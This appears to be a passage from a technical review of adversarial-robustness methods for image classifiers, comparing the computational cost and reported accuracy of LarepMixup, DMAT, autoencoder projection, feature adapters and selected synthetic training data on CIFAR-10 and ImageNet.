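AdaMixUp needs the least setup of the repairs, because its policy network and intrusion discriminator are trained alongside the classifier. But it trains the classifier on real images as well as blends, and it uses both again to update the discriminator, which shares most of the classifier's layers. It therefore makes roughly four passes through these shared layers for each one in input mixup, and it also has to run the policy network.

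VarMixup's encoder encodes each image in a single pass, so preparing CIFAR-10 takes only 50,000 passes. The amount of computation at test time depends on VarMI, which encodes, mixes, decodes and classifies each image repeatedly. If VarMI averaged 30 blends, as Mixup Inference did, classifying one image would take 30 passes through the decoder and 30 through the classifier.

AdvMix can take 35 gradient steps because it tries up to five random styles and takes up to seven steps on each. RandMix needs only one generated image, but it gave little protection against worst-case styles on faces.

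Adversarial training with five-step PGD takes six gradient computations per image. DMAT takes 12, and its five latent attack steps also pass through StyleGAN. Lin and colleagues trained on 69,480 images for at most 20 epochs, or about 6.9 million latent attack steps. If inverting their training images took 1,000 steps each, as in LarepMixup, preparing the data required ten times as many steps through the generator as training did.

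IJSAT avoids this search because its flow computes a code in one pass. But every blend is a new image with no stored code, so the flow has to run in every training step.

### LarepMixup's running time

The published timings for LarepMixup come from CIFAR-10. Training StyleGAN2-ADA took 280 epochs of about 218 seconds each, or 16.9 hours. Fine-tuning a WRN-28-10 took almost 700 seconds per epoch for 40 epochs, or about 7.7 hours. The total of 24.6 hours is more than twice the time that TRADES took on the same architecture. LarepMixup ran on an older GPU, so the gap would be smaller on equal hardware.

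The 24.6 hours do not include inversion. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and each one needs 1,000 gradient steps, for a total of 50 million. The time this takes depends on how fast the GPU runs. Suppose it inverts one image at a time at 50 steps per second, so that each image takes 20 seconds:

$$50{,}000 \times 20\text{ s} = 1{,}000{,}000\text{ s} \approx 11.6\text{ days}.$$

A GPU can invert several images this small at once, though. If batching brought the average down to one second per image, the whole set would take 13.9 hours. Both speeds are assumptions. Inversion takes longer than training the StyleGAN unless it averages less than about 1.2 seconds per image.

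The generator and the codes are reusable, so the fairest comparison is over many classifiers. Apart from that one-time work, LarepMixup takes 7.7 hours per network plus about an hour of ordinary training beforehand, roughly two hours less than TRADES. StyleGAN takes 16.9 hours and inversion 13.9, so it would take about 15 classifiers trained on the same dataset before LarepMixup saved time overall. That number would be lower on equal hardware, but LarepMixup probably isn't a quick alternative to adversarial training for a single classifier.

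Inversion takes much longer on larger datasets. The full ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images. At 20 seconds each, inverting them would take 296 days on one GPU, and larger images would make each step slower. Several GPUs can divide the work, but the total computation stays the same.

### Costs of an imperfect generator

More computation doesn't remove the generator's limits. Training can only use the variation the generator has learned, so a rare pose or colour may be missing from the mixed images. Inversion can also lose details of the original photograph that matter for classification.

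Lin and colleagues' clean accuracies give some idea of the second problem, since their classifiers trained only on rebuilt images:

| Training | Rebuilt images | Original photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 67.21% |
| Adversarial, pixels | 73.31% | 71.08% |
| Adversarial, latent codes, one step | 80.77% | 79.15% |
| Adversarial, latent codes, five steps | 78.10% | 73.88% |
| DMAT | 77.96% | 74.72% |

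Every classifier did worse on the originals, by 1.6 to 7.5 points. The comparison has no classifier trained on original photographs, so it can't show how much the rebuilding reduced accuracy. In the LarepMixup experiments, an ordinary classifier trained on photographs from the same ten categories reached 90.47%, despite using a smaller network. The training schedules and test images differed, but a gap this large suggests that rebuilding may lose useful detail.

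LarepMixup reduces this risk by including the original images in training, but its mixed images still depend on the inverted codes. If inversion makes an unusual dog look more like a cat, the mixed image will contain that error and still be labelled "dog".

Each new kind of data also needs its own round of generator training and inversion, since a StyleGAN trained on house numbers can't produce useful mixtures of animals. The LarepMixup paper suggests replacing StyleGAN with an autoencoder for network traffic or with BERT, a language model, for text. The autoencoder could turn a mixed code back into an input, but BERT was not designed to do this and would need a separate decoder. The decoded sentences might also contradict their mixed labels, as happened in the manual check of blended text.

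Most of the evidence comes from small images or datasets with few classes. The largest photographs used to test DMAT, LarepMixup and IJSAT came from ten broad ImageNet categories, and AdvMix's photographs were all faces. The full 1,000-class ImageNet includes many similar dog breeds, so a generator would have to preserve much finer distinctions, and a small change to a latent code could more easily change the correct label.

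### Projection through an autoencoder

Several methods proposed in 2025 and 2026 are meant to improve robustness without inverting a training set. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, put an autoencoder in front of the classifier. They first train it to reconstruct clean images, minimising squared error. Every image then passes through it, both during adversarial training and at test time. The autoencoder is intended to pull attacked images back towards the data manifold.

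For CIFAR-10, this autoencoder has three convolutional layers with three small filters each, for a total of 252 weights if each filter has a bias. It adds almost no computation. But each output pixel depends only on a 7 by 7 patch of the input, and the output has as many numbers as the image. A filter like this can smooth out noise, but it can't detect whether a whole image is realistic, so the term "manifold projection" overstates what it does.

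The reported gains on CIFAR-10 are very large. Distillation in this table means training the network to copy another network's outputs, without adversarial examples:

| Training, ResNet-18 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 83.75% | 58.72% | 53.51% | 48.45% |
| Adversarial, with autoencoder | 82.34% | 79.21% | 82.19% | 82.20% |
| Distillation | 87.82% | 41.24% | 9.39% | 1.86% |
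| Distillation, with autoencoder | 88.46% | 64.52% | 68.10% | 77.74% |

With the autoencoder, AutoAttack does less damage than FGSM, a reversal that also appears in some of LarepMixup's results. Adding 252 weights seems to raise the distilled network's score from 1.86% to 77.74%, which would be very surprising if the attacker knew about them.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder "must remain undetected by the adversary". An attacker who knew about it could attack the autoencoder and classifier together, which they expect would weaken the defence significantly. They suggest training many decoy autoencoders and keeping replacements in reserve. These measures take few resources, but they help keep the autoencoder secret without making the classifier itself more robust.

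Their transfer tests suggest a much lower figure than 82.20%. When they computed AutoAttack images on a separate ResNet-34, accuracy was 63.96% with the autoencoder and 61.94% without it. Transferred attacks are normally weaker than direct ones, so the direct test must have missed many adversarial images. The model may still be somewhat robust to a fully informed attacker, since it was trained on attacks against the autoencoder and classifier together.

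Li and colleagues' main experiments do not include attacks on a generator's latent code. Even perfect projection by the autoencoder would probably help little against these attacks, because the images they produce are already on the manifold.

### Adapters trained on perturbed features

Another way to save time is to run the attack through only part of the classifier. In *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) insert a small network, called an adapter, into a trained classifier. They perturb the classifier's hidden features with PGD and train the adapter to recover features that still give the correct class. In the fastest version, the original classifier's weights stay fixed.

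Perturbing features deeper in the network saves time because the attack does not compute gradients through the earlier layers. On a WRN-28-10, adapter training took 1.187 seconds per batch of 100 images when the attack changed pixels and 0.444 seconds when it changed features at the third position tested. Standard PGD training took 1.862 seconds. For 50,000 images, that is about 3.7 minutes per epoch with the deeper attack and 15.5 minutes with PGD training. The adapter converged after about 25 epochs, which would take roughly an hour and a half with the deeper attack.

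Perturbing deeper features to save computation can reduce robustness. With perturbations of the same relative size, accuracy under AutoAttack was 92.9% when training perturbed the first layer's features and 37.8% when it perturbed deeper ones. A later experiment that perturbed the deeper features reached 92.8%, probably because it allowed larger perturbations.

All these accuracies assume that the attacker knows the original classifier but not the adapter. Wu and colleagues suggest encrypting the adapter to keep it secret. When the attacker had access to everything, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 2.5%, so training an adapter for an hour and a half doesn't replace adversarial training.

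An adapter may still improve a classifier that is already robust. Adding one to a network adversarially trained on images from a diffusion model raised white-box accuracy under AutoAttack from 67.9% to 72.2%, but lowered accuracy under PGD from 74.7% to 73.7%. The adapter may have made some of AutoAttack's gradients less useful, so confirming the gain would require an adaptive attack. The result also depends on the compute-intensive training that made the network robust.

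The adapter adds about 8% to the test-time computation of DeiT-B, a vision transformer. It needs no image generator, so Wu and colleagues could train it on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They report 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest that this figure also depends on hiding the adapter from the attacker.

The experiments test pixel attacks and do not attack a generator's latent code, so they leave the method's on-manifold robustness unknown.

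### Choosing fewer synthetic images

Adding generated images to adversarial training increases the computation required, so Ghosh and colleagues try to keep only the most useful ones. They start with one million CIFAR-10-like images from a diffusion model. An ordinary classifier gives each image a label and a vector of hidden features. A clustering algorithm groups these vectors, and they favour images almost equally close to two cluster centres, since these should lie near the decision boundary.

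Choosing only boundary images led to overfitting, so the selection also includes easier ones. In a selection of 200,000 images, the best mixture had 40% near the boundary and 60% farther away. Another version fine-tunes the diffusion model to produce boundary images directly, which avoids generating all one million images.

| Generated images used | Epochs | Total time | PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
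| None | 100 | 10.7 hours | 55.4% | 49.2% |
| One million | 400 | 61.0 hours | 61.8% | 58.4% |
| 200,000 selected from one million | 100 | 19.1 hours | 60.2% | 57.2% |
| 200,000 generated near the boundary | 100 | 15.7 hours | 60.3% | 57.4% |

The shortest of these runs with generated images took about a quarter of the time of the full one and lost only one point of accuracy under AutoAttack. Most of the saving comes from training for 100 epochs instead of 400, since an epoch in these experiments contains 50,000 images however large the full set is. Ghosh and colleagues also stopped training on the full million images after 100 epochs, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 55.9%. Careful selection therefore gained 1.3 points over using every image for about the same training time, and three points over choosing 200,000 images at random.

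Training uses these images as they are, so no real photograph has to be inverted to find its code. Generating a million images took 3.9 hours. Generation time becomes a serious problem at the scale of the strongest recent models, some of which use hundreds of millions of images. At the same speed, 100 million would take 16.2 days on one GPU.

The selection method can also use real unlabelled images when no suitable generator exists. Ghosh and colleagues tried this with 852 labelled chest X-rays and a larger collection from another source. Robust accuracy was 56% with a selected tenth of the extra images, 53% with a random tenth and 58% with all of them.

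Their main experiments use pixel attacks, so they don't show whether the extra images help against on-manifold attacks. The images may well help, since more training data helped in Stutz and colleagues' experiments, and a million realistic images should cover more of the manifold than the original 50,000. Selecting images near the boundary could strengthen or weaken that effect, depending on whether latent attacks succeed mainly on ambiguous images, as they did in the Squiggles experiment.
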